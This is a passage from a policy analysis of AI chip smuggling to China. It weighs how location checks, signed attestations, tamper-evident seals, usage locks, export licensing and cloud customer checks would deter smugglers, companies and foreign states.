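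The rival estimates are lower but not fully independent. CNAS estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch based much of its dealer model on that work, and ChinaTalk also started from it to reach its figure of 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch estimates 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk 378,000, but they disagree more about how powerful the chips were. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models.

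Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Prosecutors say large numbers of Supermicro servers were going to China that month. Sun's guilty plea is now strong evidence against Huang's claim, as is Bloomberg's finding that 22 servers Dell had sold to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, ended up in Shanghai. Bloomberg's reporters checked the serial numbers with someone familiar with the sale. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

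Diverted chips are only 3% of the chips sold worldwide, but they are a third of China's supply, which export controls are meant to limit. Even the bottom of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100e, is roughly a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. So even the more defensible version of Nvidia's position, that diversion is real but negligible, holds only for Nvidia's own sales.

### What a timed reply proves

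A location check times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. The chip can therefore be no further away than

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, a cautious verifier would conclude only that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. That limit allows for radio links and some special fibres, which carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond each way. With ordinary fibre the limit would be 500 kilometres. The true distance is usually much shorter, because real cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign.

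Timing a chip's replies is precise enough for the routes in both cases. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over ordinary fibre, and at least 17 over the fastest possible link. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore, could answer in a few milliseconds. A smuggler could set up a computer in Johor to receive the messages, but it would have to forward them to Shenzhen to get the chip's signature, so the reply would take just as long.

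Taiwan is harder because part of mainland China lies within 200 kilometres of Taipei, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which side of the strait the chip was on. A limit of 1 millisecond, or 100 kilometres over ordinary fibre, would be strict enough, but honest operators might often miss it because of normal network delays. Using several servers would help, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one.

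A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, because congestion can also delay replies from a chip in a permitted place. The rule therefore has to require owners to show that their chips are in a permitted place, rather than require officials to show that they are in China. Checks don't need to be constant, because moving servers takes days or weeks. A weekly check that accepts the fastest of many replies would detect a shipment on the route the Financial Times described before it arrived.

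### What each safeguard would have caught

In the Supermicro case, the first warning from a location check would have been the chips' failure to respond after delivery. But Company-1 pretended to be storing the servers, which would have given it an excuse. The check would therefore have needed a deadline, such as a rule that every chip must come online within 30 days of delivery.

With that deadline, the servers that allegedly went to China in late April 2025 would have become overdue in late May, after the whole $510 million shipment had gone. At the average price in Epoch's figures, that shipment contained about 16,000 chips. But Company-1 had been buying since 2024. If it was already diverting servers then, it would have missed its first deadlines months earlier, and Nvidia or the Commerce Department could have stopped the supply before the largest shipments.

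An auditor could have detected the dummy servers without any new safeguard, because the H100 already carries a private key and can sign a statement of its identity. The auditor could have connected a few servers to power and asked each GPU to sign a random message, which a replica could not have done, whatever sticker it carried. Even if only one server in ten were a replica, an auditor who tested 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The auditor would have to be honest and choose which servers to test, and the alleged conspirators took care to prevent that.

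A tamper-evident module would have caught very little. It records attacks on a chip, but these smugglers allegedly moved intact chips in new boxes, so the seals would have arrived in China unbroken. An auditor might have noticed that the replicas had no proper seal, but asking for a cryptographic signature is quicker and harder to fool. The module would mainly be useful for protecting the key that signs location replies, once smugglers had a reason to steal it.

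A usage lock would have stopped the smuggled chips from working only if its licences depended on location. In Petrie's design, the owner sends the authoriser a random number from the chip and receives a licence. Company-1 looked like a legitimate customer, so it could have collected the numbers from buyers in Shenzhen, requested licences as if the chips were its own, and forwarded the licences to China. If the authoriser had also required each chip to exchange messages quickly with a server near its declared site, the chips would have stopped working when their first licence ran out.

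Once investigators identified Company-1, even a lock without a location check would have let the authoriser refuse to renew the company's licences. Every chip Company-1 had passed on, including those in China, would then have stopped working when its current licence expired. Without a lock, the buyers keep the chips even if investigators arrest the sellers.

For Megaspeed, a location check would have shown early which of the 50,000 uncatalogued GPUs were online and where. It might also have cleared the company, if it had located the missing GPUs at sites that Nvidia had not visited. Where police found empty racks, servers that report which GPUs are installed could have shown when the GPUs were removed. A usage lock would have had the same problem as with Company-1, because Megaspeed was an approved customer and could have requested licences for every chip.

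| Safeguard | Supermicro, as alleged | Megaspeed, if the chips went to China |
|---|---|---|
| Location check with a 30-day deadline | Overdue chips from the first diverted delivery, possibly in 2024 | Overdue chips within weeks of each delivery |
| Signature test by an honest auditor | Replicas exposed by August 2025 | Missing chips exposed at the first full inventory |
| Tamper-evident module | Almost nothing, since nobody attacked a chip | Almost nothing |
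| Usage lock alone | Nothing until investigators identified Company-1, then chips fail at the next renewal | Nothing until officials stopped renewing licences |
| Usage lock tied to location | Chips fail in China when the first licence expires | Chips fail in China when the first licence expires |

### Detection and prevention

Location checks and signature tests detect smuggling, and this exposes the company that bought the chips and possibly the people behind it. Detection is more useful the faster somebody acts on it. A usage lock can prevent the buyer in China from using the chips.

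Between late April and mid-May 2025, about $170 million worth of servers allegedly reached China each week. At that pace, a month's delay between a missed reply and a halt in sales would let through another $700 million worth. Spread evenly over two years, the scheme's $2.5 billion would be about $100 million a month, so a halt after three months would have stopped almost 90% of it. Since purchases grew over time, an early halt would probably have stopped even more.

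The warning also has to reach someone outside the scheme. Supermicro's compliance staff were suspicious, but a co-founder allegedly had their holds removed. If the staff had also been alerted to missing replies, the people in the scheme could have explained those away too. Nvidia or BIS would be a better recipient. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it refuses to approve a server maker's sale when the named customer is on its block list, so it can cut off a front company that buys through a server maker.

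Smugglers whose front company is detected may set up another. CNAS estimates that a shell company costs only a few thousand dollars, but according to the Financial Times, Nvidia's server makers have to show that their large customers have three years of corporate records and are not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. Megaspeed reportedly began as the renamed Singapore branch of an older gaming company, perhaps to meet the records requirement. If every front company needs such a history, replacing one takes time, so detection prevents some smuggling even though it does not disable any chips.

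Detection is weaker against sellers whom American courts cannot reach. Prosecutors charged Chang in March 2026, but he has not appeared in court. Sun will not learn his sentence until September 2027, more than two years after the largest alleged shipments. Quickly refusing new chips is therefore a more reliable penalty than prison.

### Silence, false replies and older chips

Some chips that have not been smuggled will also stop replying because they break, lose their connections, wait in warehouses or sit in secure facilities that allow no outside traffic. If 1% of an operator's 136,000 GPUs are silent for such reasons at any time, that is about 1,360 GPUs, enough to hide a small theft. Fifty thousand missing GPUs would stand out immediately. So would a small buyer whose chips all failed to reply, such as a shell company that bought 300 and never turned one on.

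Location verification would work much better against schemes like the alleged Supermicro one than against small sellers. A location check identifies the last owner on record, but the chips may have passed through several resellers since then. Journalists found dealers in China who sold dozens of chips a month, and the smallest case on Epoch's list is a student with six chips. A register that recorded each resale would help, as would a rule that operators return broken chips instead of reporting them destroyed.

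Smugglers who lied about warehouses would probably try claiming that chips had broken before they tried to extract a key. But once operators have to return failed chips and explain long gaps in their replies, faking the replies becomes more attractive. Doing this with stolen keys for Megaspeed's missing GPUs would take 50,000 separate extractions, unless a firmware flaw made the keys easy to copy. Comparing results from several timing servers run by different organisations would protect against an attacker who controlled one of them.

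Parts of the report that the chip does not sign are easier to fake. If the operator's software supplies the chip's declared address or state of repair, the operator can change either one. The reply proves only that a chip with a given key answered within a given time.

Nvidia's location feature may not cover older chips. Nvidia planned to introduce it on Blackwell chips first and was studying support for the two earlier generations, Hopper and Ampere, TRT World reported in December 2025. Epoch assumes that half of the Supermicro chips and a fifth of Megaspeed's missing ones were older than Blackwell, which is about 50,000 of the 130,000 chips in the two cases. If Nvidia can't update those models, their failure to report a location is no evidence of smuggling, and a front company could order them instead of Blackwell chips.

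Nvidia could make installing the update a condition of support or further sales for the models it can update. Smugglers' customers already do without official support, so losing it would not deter them. Losing future sales would deter a front company that wanted another delivery. Either way, officials would need a list of which chips should be able to reply, because otherwise anyone could claim that a chip that didn't reply was too old.

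### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia now requires AI cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, a software agent that reports on their GPUs and times the GPUs' responses to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia says the Commerce Department can use the results in its audits. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that chips are where they should be.

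Nvidia had not released this software when the alleged Supermicro shipments took place, so these cases are not evidence of how well it works. It would need to cover more chips to match the scale of the smuggling. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The Supermicro case also shows the limits of site visits, since the alleged conspirators had prepared for them. A broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch still counts the order among the chips smuggled into China.

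Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse to meet the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could refuse to sell to them, but it earns money from those sales and has been slow to accept evidence of diversion. A rule that the Commerce Department enforced would not depend on Nvidia's willingness to lose customers.

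The requirement also does not cover companies in the United States, where some alleged smugglers operate. Investigators in Texas broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and in autumn 2026 prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. A smuggler who bought chips as an American customer would not have to install the software.

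### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which its leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. A defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but as of 4 December 2026 this year's was not law, and lawmakers had not published the final text. By November the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

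The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to detect whether a chip had been diverted, as far as was practicable with the techniques available when the bill became law. The bill also bars the department from requiring a kill switch, so the department could require detection but not the usage locks that would disable chips in China.

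The department could choose a much weaker mechanism than location verification. Newsroom America lists three options: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee text would accept "periodic on-site audits" alone. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is sound, because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. The Supermicro indictment alleges that people did so for both an audit and a government inspection. Company statements would be weaker still, since Company-1 allegedly supplied false ones for as long as Supermicro asked for them.

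If the bill became law around the end of 2026 and kept the committee's deadline, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027. Like Nvidia's rule, it would probably miss chips sold to American buyers, because it covers chips sent abroad and a smuggler would not declare the export. Chip makers could close this gap by putting the feature in every chip, which may also be simpler than making two versions.

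### The November 2026 licensing rules

Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

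The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The threshold is a combined 12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s, counting linked data centres together. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if a data centre starts renting them to such companies (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

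Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. BIS maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies was already illegal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this claim with some sarcasm, since exporters had understood otherwise.

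Licensing helps against smuggling by letting officials examine an order before the chips leave. Company-1's orders would have needed a licence if it was in one of the five listed countries, though prosecutors say only that it was in South-East Asia. An official might have asked how a little-known company planned to power billions of dollars' worth of servers. But Company-1 allegedly had false leases to answer that question, and smugglers could move to an unlisted neighbouring country until BIS listed it.

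Licences and location checks make up for each other's weaknesses. A licence records where the chips are supposed to go, and without that record officials cannot tell whether a location check that shows a chip in Thailand is suspicious. Officials can use location checks to test the licence holder's claims after delivery, when paperwork is easiest to forge.

### Whether tracking creates new weaknesses

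Nvidia denies that location features are the backdoors that China's regulator asked about. According to TRT World, security specialists say engineers can build location verification without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. This is plausible for the basic check, because neither the server's message nor the chip's signed reply needs to contain anything about the customer's work.

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for monitoring the health, integrity and inventory of an operator's GPUs, and it requires software on the operator's own machines. Attackers can try to exploit that software, and an attacker who corrupted an update might reach many data centres at once. The collected data would also be valuable, because a list of the locations of most of the advanced AI chips outside the United States would interest foreign intelligence agencies, thieves and, in a war, anyone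 choosing targets.

Most of this risk falls on honest customers, because smugglers avoid installing the software. That is a good reason to make the required check as small as possible and leave health monitoring optional. It would also help to publish the code, store only whether a chip passed and not its full history, and sign location replies with a key used for nothing else. These steps would not make the check less useful against a front company like the one in the Supermicro indictment, which would have been caught when its chips failed to respond.

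## Companies that hold chips legally

Most advanced AI chips belong to companies that bought them lawfully. Five American hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Their chips would pass any location check, but the owners can still break rules about how they use them. A developer might train a model above a legal threshold without declaring it, or a cloud company might rent chips to a customer it should have refused. An owner whose licence has lapsed might keep using its chips.

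Some of these rules are contract terms, not laws. O'Gara and colleagues mention buyers who linked many Nvidia gaming chips to train AI, which Nvidia's terms of service forbid.

These companies differ from smugglers mainly in how much they can lose. They have an address that inspectors can visit, auditors who check their accounts, and staff who may report them. Courts can seize their money and buildings, whereas the people behind a shell company can abandon it. A safeguard can therefore deter an established company without making cheating impossible, as long as the company expects to lose more than it gains by cheating.

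### The expected penalty

A company that treats a violation purely as a business decision compares the gain, G, with the penalty, L, multiplied by the probability p that someone catches and punishes it. Cheating pays when

G > p × L

The penalty includes fines, lost contracts and chips that Nvidia refuses to deliver.

Suppose a law requires developers to declare any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in a former American executive order. A company with 100,000 H100s secretly uses 20,000 of them for a run of that size, which takes about 145 days if the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed. Hiding the run saves the company $50 million in tests and delays, but it would lose $400 million if regulators caught it. Cheating therefore pays as long as the chance of being caught is below 12.5%.

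Inspectors visit once a year, on a random day. The visit has a 40% chance of falling during the run, but the company can pause the run or pass it off as something else. If inspectors recognise the run in one in five of the visits that fall during it, the chance of detection, p, is 8% and the expected penalty is $32 million, so the company cheats.

Suppose each chip keeps a tamper-evident log of how much it has computed and which other chips it worked with. The log remains after the run ends, so inspectors can come at any later date. To hide the run, the company has to tamper with 20,000 chips, a fifth of its stock. Inspectors test 50 chips at random. Even if the seals reveal only a tenth of all tampering, each test has a 2% chance of exposing the company, and the chance that at least one test does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

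| Inspection | Chance that inspectors catch the company | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly visit, no lasting record | 8% | $32 million |
| Yearly visit, seals that reveal half of all tampering | 99.5% | $398 million |
| Yearly visit, seals that reveal a tenth of all tampering | 64% | $254 million |
| The same poor seals, but only one company in three ever gets a visit | 21% | $85 million |

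These invented numbers illustrate why tamper-proof hardware may be unnecessary for these companies. With any of the seals in the table, the expected penalty exceeds the $50 million gain, even though a skilled attacker could open most of the chips unnoticed.

The calculation assumes that each seal fails independently. If the company finds a firmware flaw that lets it rewrite every log without a trace, testing more chips won't help, and p falls back to 8%. The calculation also assumes that the company can't swap the chips it has tampered with for clean ones, so inspectors need a register of serial numbers.

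Raising the probability of detection (p) can deter a developer only if the penalty (L) is larger than the expected gain (G). If a developer expects a secret run to put it far enough ahead of its rivals to earn $1 billion, a $400 million penalty won't deter it even when detection is certain. Governments can raise L by suspending chip deliveries or withdrawing permission to operate, but they may hesitate to ruin a company they regard as a national asset. Imprisoning executives avoids part of this problem because it punishes the people who made the decision and leaves the company running.

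The table also leaves out informants. If 40 people know that a run is illegal and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 55%, far above the 12.5% needed. The true figure could be much lower, because colleagues influence each other and a company can tell most of its engineers that it has declared the run. Tampering with 20,000 chips makes secrecy harder, because the technicians who do it know that something is wrong. Informants also need somebody outside the company to tell, because managers can overrule an internal warning, as allegedly happened at Supermicro.

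### What cloud records and audits already provide

Existing rules rely on companies' own figures. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the American order required reports until it was revoked in January 2025. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the numbers developers report.

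When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has a separate record of how many hours each customer uses them, how they are networked and how much power they draw. It already collects this data, mostly for billing and fraud detection. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, so a provider might set a warning at 35 million.

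Chip-hours don't show what the customer used the chips for. Researchers have trained classifiers that distinguish AI training from other work by its use of power, memory and network connections. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only where customers were not trying to disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, a classifier would raise many false alarms when training is rare. If 10 jobs in 1,000 are AI training and the classifier mislabels 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, it flags about 9 or 10 real training jobs and about 50 others.

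A provider's records cover only its own chips. A customer can split its work among several providers, and no provider has records of chips that a developer owns. Google and Meta own their chips, so an auditor has to rely on the companies' own logs to learn what those chips did. Chip safeguards add most to an audit in this situation. If each chip signs its own record, the auditor can compare the company's logs with a record that the company would find hard to alter.

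Signed records could also make companies more willing to accept audits, which might otherwise expose trade secrets. The Institute for Progress suggests in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that chips could certify that a model had passed an evaluation, or how much computation went into training it, without revealing anything else about it.

### When software is enough

Heim, who studies how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, has argued that software or firmware may work as well as new hardware for some purposes. Location checks support his argument. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that timing-based checks seemed feasible and fairly cheap to add purely in software. Nvidia has since shown with Fleet Intelligence that a chip maker can distribute such software widely, at least to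 customers who want to keep buying its chips.

The argument also applies to records of use. The H100 already counts its operations and measures its traffic with other chips. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a safeguard against a determined attacker, because engineers built them for debugging and an owner can reach them through the firmware, but would use them for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate. The H100 accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, so if that firmware kept a log and the chip signed it, an owner would have to find a flaw or physically attack the chip to falsify the log.

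New hardware mainly adds protection against physical attack. A large company could afford such an attack, but it would have to damage thousands of its own expensive chips and trust everyone involved to keep quiet. For most rules on companies, the risk of this seems small compared with the five and a half to eight years that new hardware might take to reach enough data centres.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on the flexHEG design, considers software and firmware changes as well as new and retrofitted hardware. The case for sealed hardware is much stronger between rival governments than within one country, because a regulator can have an auditor or cloud company it trusts check a domestic developer, while rival governments have no inspector they both trust.

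Ordinary software provides weaker evidence than firmware because the owner controls the computer the software runs on and can feed it false data. This is a bigger problem with a distant, rarely inspected company that profits from the customers it is supposed to refuse than with an owner that has to let inspectors in.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A company can let the wrong customer use its chips without moving them or breaking their seals, so no check on location or seals can detect this. A chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

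Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global finding reported by The Korea Times. The property consultancy Knight Frank found that social media companies took 61% of the capacity leased there in the first half of 2025, according to w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*. Knight Frank did not give the companies' nationality.

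S&P's 65% figure is for data-centre capacity, which usually means electrical power. Some of that power supplies ordinary servers, so the figure does not show what share of Johor's AI chips Chinese companies use. American rules bar companies headquartered in China from buying advanced chips even for use abroad, so the chips in a building they lease generally belong to a cloud company that rents them out.

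ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese customers rented about 1.03 million H100e abroad, the largest and least certain part of its total for China. Zakaria started from known projects, such as a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle, and gave each a range of possible sizes. He then scaled up the sum to allow for undiscovered rentals. He asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, but none would tell him.

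Until November 2026 this business appeared to be legal. A 2023 US rule barred the export of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power, according to The National Law Review. BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

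BIS's new licensing rule covers large rentals, but WilmerHale notes that the bureau earlier backed a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. A court might therefore rule that BIS has exceeded its authority. That would remove the main legal obstacle to renting, and no chip safeguard now on sale would replace it.

### Customer checks

The most direct remedy is to make cloud companies find out who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari lists the usual questions: who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. BIS's new rule presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use if a data centre won't share what it has learned about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for a restricted company,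 so the company cannot escape it just by hiring someone else to do the training.

Renting out chips gives more control over access than selling them, because a cloud company can close a customer's account immediately and the customer has no chip to keep. This does what a usage lock is meant to do, without changing the chip. The cloud company also continues to receive information about the customer, including who pays the bills and how much computing power they use.

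But the company has to want to act. A company that rents 10,000 H100s to a barred customer at $2 an hour each brings in about $175 million a year. It gains nothing by breaking the rule if another customer would pay the same, but it gains nearly all the rent if the chips would otherwise sit idle. In that case, with a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about $700 million to deter it.

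Only 1.1% of Johor's data-centre capacity was vacant in the first half of 2025, which suggests that a landlord there could easily replace one tenant. But if Chinese companies lease 65% of the capacity, landlords could not easily replace all of them at once. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment still has a lot to lose, and may value that supply more than the rent from Chinese tenants.

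Customers can also split their rentals among providers. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would have more than nine times BIS's threshold of roughly 760, though no single rental would exceed it. The chips would be too scattered for ordinary large-scale training, but they could run trained models well. Providers could detect this by reporting large rentals to a common register, but only if they recognised the same customer under ten different company names.

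### Checking the workload

Identity checks can't show what a customer is doing with the chips. This matters under the new BIS rule because its exemption for commercial recommendation systems excludes those that include generative models, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A social media company could rent thousands of chips to recommend videos and later use them to train a language model. The data centre would need permission for the change, but someone would have to notice the change first.

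Workload attestation could provide the evidence by extending the signed statement about a chip's firmware to the program the customer runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, examines this idea in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A sealed-off area of the processor records which software runs and restricts what it can do, and an outsider can ask for signed proof. The provider could then require proof that a customer was running an approved recommendation program, without seeing the customer's data.

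The proof has to cover everything that runs on the chips, because a customer could otherwise attest to an approved program and run another one alongside it. Somebody also has to check that each program can't be used to train a language model, which is difficult because permitted work and language model training use much the same arithmetic. Limits on the number of chips that can communicate quickly might be easier to verify. Ansari rates cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, so for now safeguards will have to rely mainly on customer checks.

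Attestation can't replace customer checks, because a chip can sign a statement about a program but holds no information about who owns the company that rented the chip. A Chinese company that rented through a Singaporean subsidiary would produce the same attestation as a Singaporean company running the same software.

### Which misconduct chip safeguards reach

Chip safeguards are most useful against misconduct that leaves a trace on the company's own chips, and least useful when the offence depends on who the customer is.

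| Misconduct | What a chip safeguard adds | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training on the company's own chips | A lasting record that the owner can't quietly alter | Occasional inspections and a declared total to compare |
| Undeclared training split among cloud companies | A record of each chip's share | Providers that combine their chip-hour records |
| Renting to a barred customer | Almost nothing about the customer, but possibly proof of what it ran | Customer checks and a threat to the provider's chip supply |
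| Computing after a licence lapses | A record of the use, or a lock that prevents it | A court or supplier that will penalise the company |
| Gaming chips used in data centres | Nothing unless the maker adds safeguards to cheap chips too | Enforcement of the sales contract |

Undeclared training is the strongest argument for new safeguards because the largest developers that own their chips have no cloud company that could contradict what they declare. The argument is weaker for developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because their cloud companies already know how many chips they use and gain little by lying for them.

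Lawful owners in China are harder to deter, even though they too have addresses, staff and assets. Records released by a House of Representatives committee show that American chip makers have approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. The Pentagon has identified some of these buyers as having ties to the Chinese military, according to the Korea Times. If one of them passed its chips to a military laboratory, American inspectors would have little chance of examining the seals, and an American court could do little to punish the buyer. The buyer would mostly risk losing future deliveries, so the decision to approve the sale matters far more than any tamper-evident record on the chip.

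## Lesser states

A regulator can fine a company, close its data centre and imprison its executives. It can do none of this to a foreign government, which can also keep inspectors away from chips on its soil. The main penalty left is to stop selling chips to that country, which would hurt some lesser states much more than others. Rich buyers of large clusters would lose a great deal, and countries that chips pass through would lose investment. Sanctioned states would lose little, because American sellers already withhold nearly everything they can from them.

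### Wealthy buyers in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want large clusters of the newest chips, both for their own AI companies and to rent out. The United States has approved exports of up to about 88,000 H100e each to G42 and Humain, on the condition that both companies meet security and reporting rules. Neither state is known to have a laboratory that could edit the circuits of an advanced chip, so each would have to hire people who could.

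Their clusters also age quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within a few years, so anyone who wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. A Gulf company caught tampering could lose its privileged status. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for the Emirates since November 2026 unless a deal involves only preapproved companies.

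While relations with Washington are good, a Gulf state gains little by breaking a usage lock, because its chips already work. Its most plausible motive is to have a bypass ready that would keep its clusters running if the United States withdrew permission. The state could develop the bypass on a few dozen chips and leave the rest alone, so inspectors would probably find nothing. Fear of losing future chips therefore does little to prevent the research, though it does discourage the state from using the bypass.

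### Countries that chips pass through

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand want data centres and the money they bring. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved.

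These governments have no obvious reason to attack the chips themselves. They matter because companies on their territory divert chips and officials may not look hard for the diversion. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Location checks would help a government like Malaysia's find diverted chips that its customs officers had missed, if it wanted to find them.

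Malaysia would lose money if its data centres could not get chips, but its economy would survive. The bank CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption that also postpones a quarter of construction, would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. By comparison, the economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Malaysia has more to lose if it falls out with Washington altogether. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion (about $15 billion), against about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. The Commerce Department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA reports.

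Malaysia's response suggests that this pressure works. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. The Malaysian government then told data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Its trade minister had already said that operators would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. But cutting off a few disgraced companies is easy, and the government acted after the scandal, when any missing chips were long gone.

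### Sanctioned states

Russia, Iran and North Korea are under American arms embargoes and cannot lawfully buy advanced American chips. Some Russian and Iranian buyers get the chips from dealers in Shenzhen. These buyers receive no support from Nvidia and expect none, so if they are caught they lose a shipment and perhaps a dealer. A threat to cut off future supply works only on the companies and countries that sell to them.

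North Korea is much better at hacking than at chip engineering. Russia has its own chip factories, though they are far behind the leading edge, and its intelligence services have long experience attacking other countries' equipment. It is probably the strongest of the three at physical attacks.

A well-made lock is also safer because these states can get few chips over which to spread the cost of breaking it. A $1 billion project to break it, spread over 2,000 chips, costs $500,000 a chip. That is more than the roughly $375,000 that dealers in Shenzhen were asking for Nvidia's B300 in November 2026, so a sanctioned state would do better to buy chips that somebody else had already unlocked. A firmware lock offers much less protection. If a flaw in it cost $2.5 million, the top price in RAND's figures for previously unknown software flaws, the cost over 2,000 chips would be only $1,250 each.

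A good lock would therefore probably hold against a sanctioned state acting alone, but not once dealers resold chips that Chinese workshops had unlocked.

### Whether a rich state could break a lock

Petrie's off-switch is designed to resist a secret project with $1 billion to spend, and a Gulf state could afford such a project. A chip like those in the Gulf approvals cost about $50,000 in an American server in mid-2026, so 35,000 of them would cost about $1.75 billion. Spending $1 billion on a bypass to protect against a shutdown would cost a state with one such cluster about 57% of what it had spent on chips, but a state with ten only about 6%.

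Lesser states can also afford the equipment, which costs up to $2 million for a laboratory, but specialists are harder to get. Most people who work on the circuits of the newest chips are employed by a few companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, or by the firms that make those companies' tools. A Gulf state could offer them several times their salaries and promise not to extradite them, but many would have to give up travelling home.

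The Emirates have hired foreign experts for secret work before. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military staff agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve charges over hacking services that an Emirati company had provided to its government. The case shows that a state can buy rare skills, though the work may not stay secret. But skilled hackers are much more common than people who can alter a chip with transistors a few nanometres wide.

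A Gulf state might find a firmware flaw within a year or two, with a team small enough to stay secret. Unlocking thousands of chips by hand would take dozens of laboratories and several hundred staff, and somebody would probably notice. The state could instead ask China to do the work, but it would depend on China's goodwill and could expect the United States to stop supplying it with chips if the arrangement became known.

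### Conditional export

Safeguards can be useful even against a state that can break them, if they change what a seller is willing to approve. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga of the Institute for Progress, proposes that export restrictions depend on how well a chip resists smuggling and misuse. Chips with approved security features would face lighter rules, giving chip makers a commercial reason to develop them.

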